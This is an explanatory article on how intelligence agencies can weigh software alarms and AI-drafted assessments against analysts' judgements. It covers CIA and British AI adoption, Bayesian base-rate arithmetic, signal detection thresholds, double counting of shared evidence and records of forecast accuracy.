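# When intelligence analysts and AI warnings disagree: how agencies can weigh machine output against expert judgement

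## How machine warnings and analysts' assessments come to conflict

Warning intelligence is intelligence work meant to alert a government to an attack, a war or another serious threat early enough for it to act. In the United States it took shape after the Second World War, when the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was still recent, and for decades it consisted of people reading reports and arguing over what they meant. Software now does some of the reading, and it can flag unusual activity, estimate how likely an event is, or write an assessment in prose. Its output sometimes contradicts the responsible analyst's judgement, and someone has to decide which to act on.

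A machine warning is an alarm, probability or written assessment from software that indicates a threat exists or is growing. An analyst's assessment is a human judgement of the same question, based on all the reporting the analyst has. The decision-maker is the official or commander who acts on intelligence.

### What counts as a warning

The intelligence profession has never agreed on what "warning" means. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed the literature and found writers using "strategic", "operational" and "tactical" warning in contradictory ways. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook that began as classified training material in the early 1970s, defines strategic warning as a judgement, possibly weeks or months ahead, that hostile action is probable. Tactical warning, in her definition, is what a front-line commander gets from radar or another sensor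 once the attackers are already moving. A CIA memorandum instead uses tactical warning to cover when, where and how an adversary will strike, and strategic warning to cover changes in the threat that should make officials rethink their readiness. Warning can also extend beyond hostile action, as the US Department of Defense (2013) includes political and economic instability among the things its warning staff must watch for.

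The distinction matters a good deal for machines because events show within minutes or hours whether a radar track was a real aircraft. But a judgement that a neighbour is preparing for war next spring can, in Grabo's words, be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late".

Writers on warning also disagree about probability. Grabo calls warning an assessment of probabilities. Proctor argues that it requires attention to possibilities over probabilities, and contrasts this with the ordinary analyst's habit of reporting the most likely outcome. Their positions overlap, since Grabo also lists the neglect of unlikely but very dangerous threats among the recurring failures. But they differ enough that two competent analysts could accept a computer's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of war and still reach opposite decisions about whether to warn.

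### The path of a report

The US intelligence community's official account, *How the IC Works*, divides the work into six steps. Policymakers set priorities. Agencies collect information from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite images and public material. Specialists then translate, decode and otherwise turn the raw data into something readable. Analysts weigh the results, add context and write "finished" intelligence, which goes to officials in products such as the President's Daily Brief. Evaluation continues throughout.

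Diagrams of this kind leave out most of the people between the analyst and the reader. Supervisors read the draft, other offices and agencies negotiate the wording ("coordination"), and editors shorten it. Formal rules govern some of these steps. Grabo complained that bringing in more people often diluted a judgement for the sake of unanimity, and observed that in crises the most nearly correct view had often belonged to a minority inside every agency. This is a warning specialist's view, drawn largely from famous crises, and histories are less likely to record the minorities who were wrong.

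A warning that gets past the reviewers may still not be acted on. Chinese troops first appeared in the Korean fighting in late October 1950. By 15 November an interagency committee in Washington had reached a judgement that, in Grabo's reading, gave substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. When the offensive came on 26 November, nobody had ordered a halt to the American and allied advance or prepared a defence against such an attack.

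Machine output can join this path at several points. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) expected it to enter during collection or processing. An "all-source" analyst, who draws on every type of reporting, would then put it in context and explain its limits. That would make the machine one more source, and analysts have long practice in doubting sources. Software that drafts or checks the assessment itself has a role closer to that of a colleague or reviewer.

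### Detectors, statistical models and language models

A detector flags an object or an anomaly. Radar is the classic example, and software that recognises objects in images does the same job with a different sensor. The idea behind anomaly detection is older than the software. From about 1948, US agencies compiled "indicator lists" of steps an enemy would probably take before a war, and analysts watched for signs of each one. Proctor describes the modern version in the US defence warning handbook: analysts write down what normal looks like, then look for departures from it. A detector's output shows only that an object is present or that something is unusual, with no explanation of why.

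A statistical model takes in many measurements and returns a probability, or a score that people read as one. For one exercise, Hughes and colleagues gave 16 senior British officials an election-security scenario with invented outputs from a model of this kind, a machine-learning classifier, which sorts cases into categories. Such a classifier might score social media accounts on how likely each is to belong to a foreign influence campaign. Its scores depend on the examples in its training data, and the world changes after those examples are collected. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases.

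A language model can produce a whole assessment with judgements, reasons and caveats. One example is the CIA's first AI-generated report, which the agency disclosed in April 2026. The model has already done the interpretation, and its output has the same format as an analyst's own work, which makes errors harder to spot by eye. In an interview with Fortune (2024) about the CIA's use of such systems, a technologist likened a model that fabricates to a drunk friend at a bar, useful for unconventional ideas but a poor choice for designing an aeroplane.

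### How far the agencies have gone

At the time of that interview, the only language model the CIA had disclosed was Osiris, a tool for sorting publicly available information. Two years later, on 9 April 2026, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington nonprofit. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

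It is unclear exactly what that report was. Politico (2026) called it autonomous, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing a text with no human involvement. The host's own summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it "AI-assisted", a much weaker claim. None of these accounts gives the report's subject or mentions whether an officer checked it before it was sent out. "Intelligence report" could also mean anything from a summary of one source's information to a finished assessment. The disclosure therefore doesn't establish that an unreviewed machine assessment has reached a policymaker.

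Ellis said that within a couple of years AI "coworkers" will be built into all of the agency's analytic platforms, where they will draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis, and flag trends. Within a decade, he said, officers will manage teams of AI agents. Defense One reported his promise that the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but this is difficult to reconcile with having them draft key judgements. Those are the conclusions at the top of a paper, and Grabo advised analysts to assume that a busy official may read only the first paragraph. Writing the first version of that paragraph takes a fair amount of thinking. If similar software also checks the draft against the standards, an analyst who disagrees may have to challenge both the machine's draft and the machine's review of it.

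In prepared remarks on 30 June 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists, and would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow". Acquiring a new tool and assessing its security had often taken three years or more, he said, and the agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. A tool that arrives quickly may have little record of how often it has been right, and an analyst would want that record when disagreeing with its warning.

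Outside the CIA, the Pentagon revised its principles in mid-2026 for using AI to choose battle targets. Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, described a shift from humans taking the first step to AI initiating action while humans monitor it. Targeting differs from intelligence assessment, but the change shows how a default can shift. A person who doubts the machine must now step in to stop an action that they could previously have declined to start.

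British officials have disclosed less about particular systems and more about their reasoning. In their foreword to the study by Hughes and colleagues, the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ wrote that AI was not new to GCHQ or to the assessment community. Hughes and colleagues, who drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 participants as well as the exercise, argue that refusing to use AI could breach Britain's standard of comprehensive coverage, because analysts would miss patterns in data they have no time to read. They also leave responsibility with the body that produces the assessment, whatever tools it used.

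### Four kinds of conflict

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the ways a machine and an analyst can disagree. Country A keeps an armoured division near its border with country B. Software compares each day's satellite images of the division's garrison with a baseline of normal activity, and an analyst has followed the same border for ten years.

**The machine raises an alarm and the analyst does not.** One September morning the software flags two hundred vehicles outside their sheds. The analyst is not alarmed, because country A holds an exercise every September and has invited foreign attachés to watch. The analyst may well be right, but real preparations for an attack could look the same. Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in June 1968 ostensibly for an exercise, and the invasion followed in August. The order in which people hear the two views can also matter. Hughes and colleagues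 sketch a case in which an early AI-based report of an imminent attack continues to influence officials' perception after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower.

**The analyst is worried and the machine gives no alarm.** Suppose instead that A's foreign minister cancels a trip and a trusted source reports that officers have lost their leave, while the software flags nothing. There may be nothing to flag, but the software detects only vehicles, so it could not have picked up either clue. Grabo observed that human reporting sometimes brings fewer new signs in the last ten days or two weeks before an attack than in the weeks before, because the preparations are complete. A detector that responds to change would therefore have less to respond to in that period. If its baseline also updates automatically, it will eventually treat two hundred vehicles parked in the open as normal. Unlike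 a committee's written "no threat", the absence of an alarm is ambiguous. It can mean that the software processed the evidence and found nothing, or that the evidence never reached it.

**The model and the analyst give different probabilities.** A model puts the chance of an attack at 8 per cent, and the analyst calls an attack likely. The two estimates may cover different periods or events, which is worth checking before anyone argues over who is right. The model's figure may refer to the next thirty days and the analyst's to the whole winter, or the model may count only a full invasion while the analyst includes shelling. If the estimates still differ once the period and event match, the gap comes from different evidence or from different weights on the same evidence. A small gap also deserves some suspicion, because an analyst who saw the model's figure first has not given an independent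 second opinion.

**The analyst and the machine agree on the facts but differ on intent.** Both identify the same vehicles, fuel trucks and field hospital. A language model drafts an assessment that state A intends to attack, while the analyst thinks A wants to frighten state B into a concession. Grabo's rule of thumb supports the model's assessment: states do not ordinarily pay for a great military build-up without expecting to use it, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best single sign of intent. But the shared facts may be less reliable than they look. Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the 1950 offensive were probably at least double most estimates of the time. The officials whom Hughes and colleagues studied generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to determine causes, so a machine judgement about motive is likely to meet the most resistance.

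### What each side may not know

Many of these conflicts arise because the software and the analyst have different information. Software can process far more material than a person, and it does not tire in a crisis, when, according to Grabo, the number of items an analyst ought to deal with can rise tenfold. Before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, US intelligence held important evidence that apparently never reached senior officials, partly because there was so much of it. In 1962, one group of American analysts worked on the Soviet Union and Berlin while another worked on Latin America, and they mostly failed to connect Soviet expectations about Berlin with what was happening in Cuba. A system with access to both groups' files might have made that connection, but it might equally have linked many unrelated facts, which someone would also have had to review.

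Analysts have an advantage partly because they know the context, such as how a government has bluffed before or what a particular general means by a phrase. Hughes and colleagues doubt that AI systems will reliably account for such cultural and political detail. They also point out that an analyst can catch the resulting errors only if their knowledge of the subject is better than the model's, which nobody can guarantee.

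Secrecy can also leave analysts and machines with different information. In the week between the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy's announcement of it, the intelligence community could not mention the missiles in any of its usual publications. A language model working from those publications would have written a fluent assessment of Cuba that left out the missiles. An analyst who had not been told about them would have left them out too. Access to the most sensitive reporting therefore varies between individual analysts and systems, and analysts don't have it simply because they are human.

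### Names for the errors

A false alarm is a warning of something that does not happen or is not there. A miss is a real threat for which no warning came. Both terms apply to people and machines. They are easy to apply to a radar track but can mislead when applied to a judgement about intent. Grabo argues that the United States was prepared to attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in 1962, and held back because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. A Soviet analyst who had warned of an American attack would have been right about the danger, but the warning would still count as a false alarm on a simple scorecard.

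Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, as when an analyst forwards a flagged "missile launcher" without opening the image. Experimenters have studied it mostly outside intelligence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output despite evidence that relying on it would give better results. The definition requires this evidence because analysts should ignore a bad tool. Hughes and colleagues describe a possible example, in which officials disregard one AI system because a different one recently failed in public. This would be algorithm aversion if the system they disregarded had a good record.

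The base rate is how often an event occurs in comparable situations. If one in twenty past build-ups on A's border ended in an attack, the base rate is 5 per cent. The figure depends on which situations count as comparable. An analyst might count only build-ups by A under its present government, perhaps three in all, while a statistical model might use every mobilisation in the world since 1945. The analyst and the model can therefore start from very different base rates, even before this morning's images are considered.

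## What a single alarm is worth when attacks are rare

Suppose the software watching country A's garrison raises an alarm on 90 per cent of the days when an attack is coming and on only 1 per cent of quiet days. If attacks come on 1 day in 1,000 and the software raises an alarm this morning, the chance that an attack is coming is about 8 per cent, not 90 per cent.

Suppose attacks occur on 100 of 100,000 days and the system catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the 99,900 quiet days, or 999 days. Of the 1,089 alarms, only 90, or 8.3 per cent, precede a real attack.

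*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states that, in general, a flag becomes less reliable once the expected false alarms are about as numerous as the expected hits, and that its reliability collapses when they far outnumber the hits. Here there are eleven expected false alarms for every expected hit, and the fall from 90 per cent to 8 can fairly be called a collapse. But an attack is still about eighty times more likely after the alarm than before it.

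### Bayes' rule, step by step

Bayes' rule is a method for revising a probability given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of tests at the CIA, Zlotnick writes the rule as R = PL. The revised odds (R) equal the prior odds (P) multiplied by the likelihood ratio (L), which is how many times as often the evidence appears when a hypothesis is true as when it is false. If troops deploy to a border twice as often before a war as at other times, a deployment has a likelihood ratio of 2, so seeing one doubles the estimated odds of war.

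For this morning's alarm the steps are:

1. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 999.
2. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 90 per cent divided by 1 per cent, which is 90.
3. The revised odds are 90 to 999.
4. As a probability, that is 90 ÷ (90 + 999), or 8.3 per cent.

Now the analyst looks at the same morning and says that no attack is coming. How much this should change the odds depends on the analyst's record. Suppose this analyst says "no attack" on 20 per cent of the days when one is coming and on 90 per cent of quiet days. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 90, or about 0.22. Multiplying by this ratio lowers the odds of an attack from 90:999 to 20:999, which is a probability of 2.0 per cent.

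The dissent cuts the risk by three-quarters, but the risk is still about twenty times higher than before the alarm. An analyst who said "no attack" every day would have a ratio of 1, so their dissent would not change the estimated risk, however often it proved correct.

The same arithmetic gives all four combinations over 100,000 days:

| Machine and analyst | Days with an attack coming | Quiet days | Chance of attack |
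|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm; analyst expects an attack | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Alarm; analyst expects no attack | 18 | 899 | 2.0% |
| No alarm; analyst expects an attack | 8 | 9,890 | 0.08% |
| No alarm; analyst expects no attack | 2 | 89,011 | 0.002% |

Even when both the analyst and the system warn, an attack is less likely than not. In the third row, where only the analyst warns, the chance of attack is slightly below the base rate of 0.1 per cent. The system's silence outweighs the analyst's warning because the system catches nine attacks in ten, while the analyst warns on one quiet day in ten. But this silence is evidence only against attacks whose preparations the system can detect.

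Human reports need the same correction for rarity. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) describes a pilot who identifies an attacking fighter as Cambodian. In tests the pilot is right 80 per cent of the time, but 85 per cent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese, so the chance that the plane was Cambodian is 41 per cent.

### What to do about a 2 per cent chance

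Whether 2 per cent is high enough to act on depends on the action. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the attack comes, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the probability of an attack is p, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose that raising the alert level at country B's border posts costs 1 million and would avert 100 million in losses if an attack came. The alert is then worth raising whenever the chance of attack is above 1 per cent. When the machine raises an alarm and the analyst dissents, the chance is 2 per cent. This would happen 917 times over the 100,000 days, and an attack would follow 18 times. Raising the alert every time would cost 917 million and avert 1.8 billion in losses.

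If a pre-emptive strike on the division would do half as much harm as it would avert, its threshold is 50 per cent, far above the 2 per cent. Even this threshold may be too low. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, express a similar rule in terms of errors, which is to act when the odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. A probability of 50 per cent means odds of one to one, so this threshold treats a needless strike as being as bad as a failure to stop an attack. Many officials would think a needless strike worse, since it would start the war they feared.

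If the analyst agrees with the machine, the chance of attack rises to 42 per cent, which is still enough for the alert but too little for the strike. Both decisions are the same whether or not the analyst agrees, so officials can raise the alert at once while the argument continues. The disagreement matters for measures with thresholds between 2 and 42 per cent, such as moving reserves to the border or evacuating a town. If officials identify those measures in advance, they will know which decisions depend on the disagreement.

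Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that military planners should not count on an unambiguous warning. The worked example supports that view, because insisting on such a warning means setting the threshold near 100 per cent for every measure, even the cheap ones, and no combination in the table reaches half that level.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimates of C and L. If the alert would avert half the damage rather than all of it, its threshold doubles to 2 per cent and the decision becomes too close to call. C may also grow with repetition. This system raises about four alarms a year, nearly all false. Crews get tired, country A may read B's alerts as preparations for war, and people stop responding to alarms that keep proving false.

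### Fewer misses mean more false alarms

An agency can make the system less sensitive to reduce the 999 false alarms, or more sensitive to reduce missed attacks. Signal detection theory, which grew out of military work on radar, describes how each change reduces one kind of error but increases the other. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends the theory for scoring intelligence judgements.

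The theory starts from the fact that evidence comes in degrees while an alarm is either on or off. The software counts vehicles outside their sheds, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the number of vehicles that will trigger the alarm. Separating power is how well the count distinguishes the days before an attack from quiet days. If the count is usually about two hundred on both kinds of day, no threshold will work well.

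One measure of separating power is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence on the two kinds of day, measured in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For the system at the border, d′ is 1.28 − (−2.33), or 3.6, and for the analyst it is 2.1. The machine is clearly better at telling the days apart, but the analyst's dissent still cut the probability of an attack by three-quarters. A weaker source can therefore still be useful if it adds new information.

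Suppose the agency now demands that the system catch 99 per cent of attacks. With d′ unchanged at 3.6, the lower threshold this requires produces false alarms on 10 per cent of quiet days. Over 100,000 days, misses fall from 10 to 1 and false alarms rise from 999 to 9,990. The chance of attack after an alarm drops to just under 1 per cent, so an alarm on its own no longer justifies even the cheap alert.

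Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. A system set to catch only half the attacks would raise about 15 false alarms in 100,000 days, and each alarm would mean a 76 per cent chance of attack. (These figures assume bell curves of equal width, which real data rarely match at the extremes.) To catch 99 per cent of attacks and keep false alarms at 1 per cent, d′ would have to rise to 4.7. Adjusting the threshold cannot raise d′, which takes a new sensor, sharper images or a better model.

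A lower false alarm rate would make each alarm more informative. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about intrusion alarms in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still produced false alarms at a rate of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000. If the border system reached 1 in 1,000 and still caught 90 per cent of attacks, the chance of an attack after an alarm would rise from 8 to 47 per cent. If the analyst dissented, it would still be 17 per cent.

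People also shift their thresholds when they are frightened. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American warship USS Stark, whose crew had tracked the plane without judging it hostile, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland suggests that the first disaster made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk false alarms. That is a conjecture about two incidents, but laboratory experiments show that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change.

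An analyst and a machine can therefore also disagree because their thresholds differ, even when they rate the evidence as equally strong. The engineers may have had orders never to miss an attack, for example, while the analyst still remembers the embarrassment of the last false alarm. Looking at the score behind the alarm and asking the analyst for a probability would quickly reveal this difference, whereas arguing about the vehicles would not.

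"Percentage correct" is therefore a poor way to judge a warning system. The border system is right on 99.0 per cent of days, but a broken one that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9 per cent. An agency choosing software should ask for the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, and ask what threshold the vendor used to measure them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios assumed that the machine and the analyst make their errors independently. This means that on a quiet day the analyst is no more likely to expect an attack when the machine has raised a false alarm than when it hasn't, and similarly for days when an attack is coming. If both are looking at the same satellite image, the assumption is probably false.

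*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same base rate. A disease affects 0.1 per cent of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, and two independent flags mean 83.1 per cent. But if both flags come from reading the same X-ray in the same way, the second adds nothing, and anyone who treats them as independent will put the chance at 83.1 per cent when it is still 6.5.

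Sources usually overlap only in part. In the border example, suppose the analyst and the software both rely on the same images, so an exercise that fools one tends to fool the other. Overall, the analyst still expects an attack on 80 per cent of the days before one and on 10 per cent of quiet days. But the analyst now expects an attack on 60 per cent of the days when the software raises a false alarm, and on 85 per cent of the days when its alarm is correct.

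The likelihood ratio for the analyst's agreement is then 85 ÷ 60, or 1.4, instead of 8. A joint warning means an 11 per cent chance of attack instead of 42. Dissent also counts for less. Its ratio is 15 ÷ 40, which leaves the chance at 3.3 per cent instead of 2.0. The alert with the low threshold is still worth raising. But an official relying on the 42 per cent figure would also have taken a measure with a 25 per cent threshold, because that figure counts the same evidence twice.

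The separate records of the machine and the analyst would not reveal the problem, since both have the same hit and false alarm rates as before. The agency has to record what the analyst thought on the days when the machine raised an alarm, preferably before the analyst knew about the alarm.

Some evidence suggests that experts make this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities. The system was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, yet seeing its output did not improve their diagnoses on average. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight, so double counting only partly explains the lack of improvement. The radiologists knew which image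 the system had used, but an intelligence analyst may not know which reports went into a model, which probably makes double counting harder to avoid.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out in theory how overlap between a machine's evidence and a person's should change the weight each gets. They define the overlap, λ, as the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. When both sides are equally capable, each side's evidence (as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio) should get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + λ). Suppose a machine and an analyst each report evidence of an attack with a likelihood ratio of 70, and attacks come on 1 day in 1,000. The chance of an attack is 83 per cent if they share no evidence, 22 per cent if they share half and 6.5 per cent if they share all of it.

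Kong and colleagues also show that a more capable machine can make a person's decisions worse. This can happen once more than half of the machine's evidence duplicates the person's own, if the person ignores that overlap but otherwise trusts the machine fully. A stronger machine then gives them more evidence to count twice. Kong and colleagues derived this result mathematically. When they fitted their model to data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with AI help, the overlap was too small to establish how far those people were neglecting it.

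People can also react too little to new evidence. CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* reports University of Michigan experiments in which students revised their odds by less than Bayes' rule justified as evidence accumulated. This caution might offset some double counting, but no agency could rely on the two errors being the same size.

Evidence can overlap even when it comes from different sources. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By then, the threats and military alerts have left only two explanations, invasion and extreme pressure short of war. The country would move its troops in either case, so the movement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even though it will look like an obvious sign of invasion in hindsight.

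An analyst can also count the base rate twice. Zlotnick notes that an analyst might disbelieve Cuban refugees who reported missiles in 1962 because Soviet missiles in Cuba seemed implausible. If the analyst discounts their reports for that reason, and the calculation also starts from low odds, the same doubt is counted twice. An analyst who dismisses the border alarm "because attacks are so rare" makes the same mistake. A dissent should rest on something that the starting odds leave out, such as the exercise that country A holds every September.

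### When nobody knows the base rate

The calculations so far assume an attack on 1 day in 1,000, but agencies rarely have such a figure. If the true rate is 1 in 100, an alarm with a dissenting analyst means a 17 per cent chance of attack. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.2 per cent, and even the cheap alert is a waste of money. Two officials who agree on how reliable the machine and the analyst are could still disagree about the alert because they assume different base rates.

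A long period without attacks does little to show how often attacks happen. If they came independently on 1 day in 1,000, a run of 1,000 days without one would still happen more than a third of the time. The detection rate is no easier to estimate. False alarms accumulate quickly, but at that rate it would take about 27 years to observe just ten attacks, by which time the enemy would have new equipment and the agency new software. For an event without precedent, there are no past cases to count. Heuer accepts that most intelligence judgements concern one-of-a-kind situations, for which no statistical probability exists. Analysts can instead offer a personal probability, like a judgement about a horse's chances of winning a race.

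Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a CIA project that used analysts' personal probabilities to track the risk of hostilities between Israel and its Arab neighbours from autumn 1974 to June 1976. Analysts chose their own starting probabilities, generally putting the chance of no major hostilities within 30 days at 70 to 95 per cent. They then judged how likely each new report would be under each hypothesis, and a formula updated the probabilities. In one illustration, an Israeli minister describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. An analyst thinks this 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent likely if it isn't, which raises the estimated chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 12. If two items seemed to overlap, the analyst rated only one, a crude but sensible guard against double counting.

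The calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did, and none of the feared hostilities occurred. That is encouraging, but a method that drifted towards "no attack" whatever the evidence would have looked just as good. Schweitzer concedes that the method's predictive value would be hard to judge until a feared event happened, and warns that it becomes less reliable when information is sparse. Zlotnick also thought such methods were hard to test, because most weeks the status quo continues and nobody can tell in advance which crises will end in surprise.

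An agency without a base rate can still calculate how common attacks must be to justify raising the alert. When the machine raises an alarm and the analyst dissents, the combined likelihood ratio is 20. With a threshold of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, the alert is worth raising if attacks come more often than about 1 day in 2,000. Officials may be able to judge whether attacks are that frequent even if they could never agree on an exact rate.

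For the strike, the same calculation shows that if the machine and the analyst both warn, and their errors really are independent, the chance of attack exceeds 50 per cent only when the base rate is above about 1 day in 720. Attacks that happen at most once every few years are too rare for anyone to tell a rate of 1 in 720 from 1 in 1,000, so a case for a strike that depends on the difference is too weak to act on.

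## How accurate machines and analysts have been

The border example used invented hit rates and false alarm rates. An agency facing a real disagreement would want each side's actual record, but it often has neither. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their forecasts, so they don't know how accurate they are or in which direction they tend to err. The public evidence comes mainly from a Canadian office that tracked its forecasts, systems that forecast armed conflict, and tournaments in which language models compete with people on questions about the news.

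### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events they rate as 70 per cent likely happen, about 20 per cent of those they rate as 20 per cent likely happen, and so on. A single forecast is not enough to judge calibration. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent may be well calibrated even if the attack comes.

The Brier score grades individual forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of attack:

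- if the attack comes, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- if it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64

A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026). Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

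Calibration alone isn't very useful. If 5 per cent of country A's build-ups end in an attack, a forecaster who says "5 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell one build-up from another. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish build-ups that end in an attack from those that don't.

For rare events, however, the reward is tiny. If attacks happen on 1 day in 1,000, a forecaster who says "0 per cent" every day scores 0.00100. The border software scores 0.00093 when its output is converted into calibrated probabilities, 8.3 per cent after an alarm and about 0.01 per cent otherwise. The two scores are almost the same, even though the software raises an alarm before nine in ten attacks and the forecaster misses them all. An average Brier score is therefore a poor guide to how well anyone warns of rare attacks.

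### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior officials. Fifteen analysts produced them between March 2005 and December 2011. Unusually, the analysts gave each forecast a number out of 10 in the internal versions of their reports, though clients never saw these numbers. Two experts from outside the division then worked out what had happened.

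The analysts did very well. About 94 per cent of their forecasts fell on the right side of 50 per cent, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Judging by the study's figures, the forecast events happened in roughly 40 or 60 per cent of cases, so someone who knew that rate and gave it as every forecast would have done worse, scoring 0.24. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating what would happen from what wouldn't.

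When the analysts erred, they were usually underconfident, giving less certain estimates than their knowledge justified. The correction that best fitted the data turned a 7.5 into a 9. They were most cautious on the harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend each judgement to sceptical managers and clients. They contrast the analysts with the political experts in Philip Tetlock's study, who were overconfident and knew that nobody would hold them personally to account.

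The score left out two groups of forecasts. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts were too vague for anyone to say clearly whether they had come true, and others had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes added each group back in turn, with middling values for the unclear outcomes or the missing probabilities, the Brier score rose only to 0.090 or 0.097. However, managers reviewed every forecast and colleagues often contributed, so the record reflects the office's work and can't show how reliable one analyst's view is when a warning arrives, before anyone has reviewed it.

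The scale is a bigger problem for warning, because it had no step between 0 and 1 out of 10. In the border example, the chance of attack was 2 per cent when the alarm sounded and the analyst disagreed, which was enough to justify the cheap alert. A Canadian analyst would have had to record that chance as either 0 or 1. Mandel and Barnes also show that making the forecasts more extreme would correct the underconfidence, cutting the typical gap between forecasts and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But their correction turns every 1 into a 0. One sample forecast put the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months at 1 out of 10, and the correction would lower it to 0. They advise other agencies to study their own records before making their forecasts more extreme. Even then, a warning office should probably leave its lowest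 forecasts unchanged.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. The scored forecasts used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. The analysts were again very well calibrated and very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, though they were again underconfident. Easy topics did not explain the result.

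The American evidence is less settled. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner compared intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where participants bet on outcomes, and concluded that the market was more accurate. Since the reports rarely contained numbers, readers had to estimate the probability that each report implied. *Too soon to tell*, a reply to the study, objects that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions. The readers' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market, and marginally more accurate once they had read the reports. Since the reports improved these forecasts, they were probably not much less accurate than the market.

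### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

Psychologists were comparing experts with statistical formulas decades before language models existed. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as which patients would recover or which parolees would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formulas did at least as well as the experts. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the counting method, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. Political forecasting looks similar. According to Mandel and Barnes, even the best of Tetlock's political experts did far worse than the better statistical models he tested.

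The formulas did better partly because they are consistent. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, whereas a doctor's answer can change from one day to the next. Consistency also helps an agency sort thousands of satellite images. But the formulas in these studies also drew on hundreds of past cases of roughly the same kind with known outcomes, and nobody has hundreds of past decisions by country A's present government on whether to invade.

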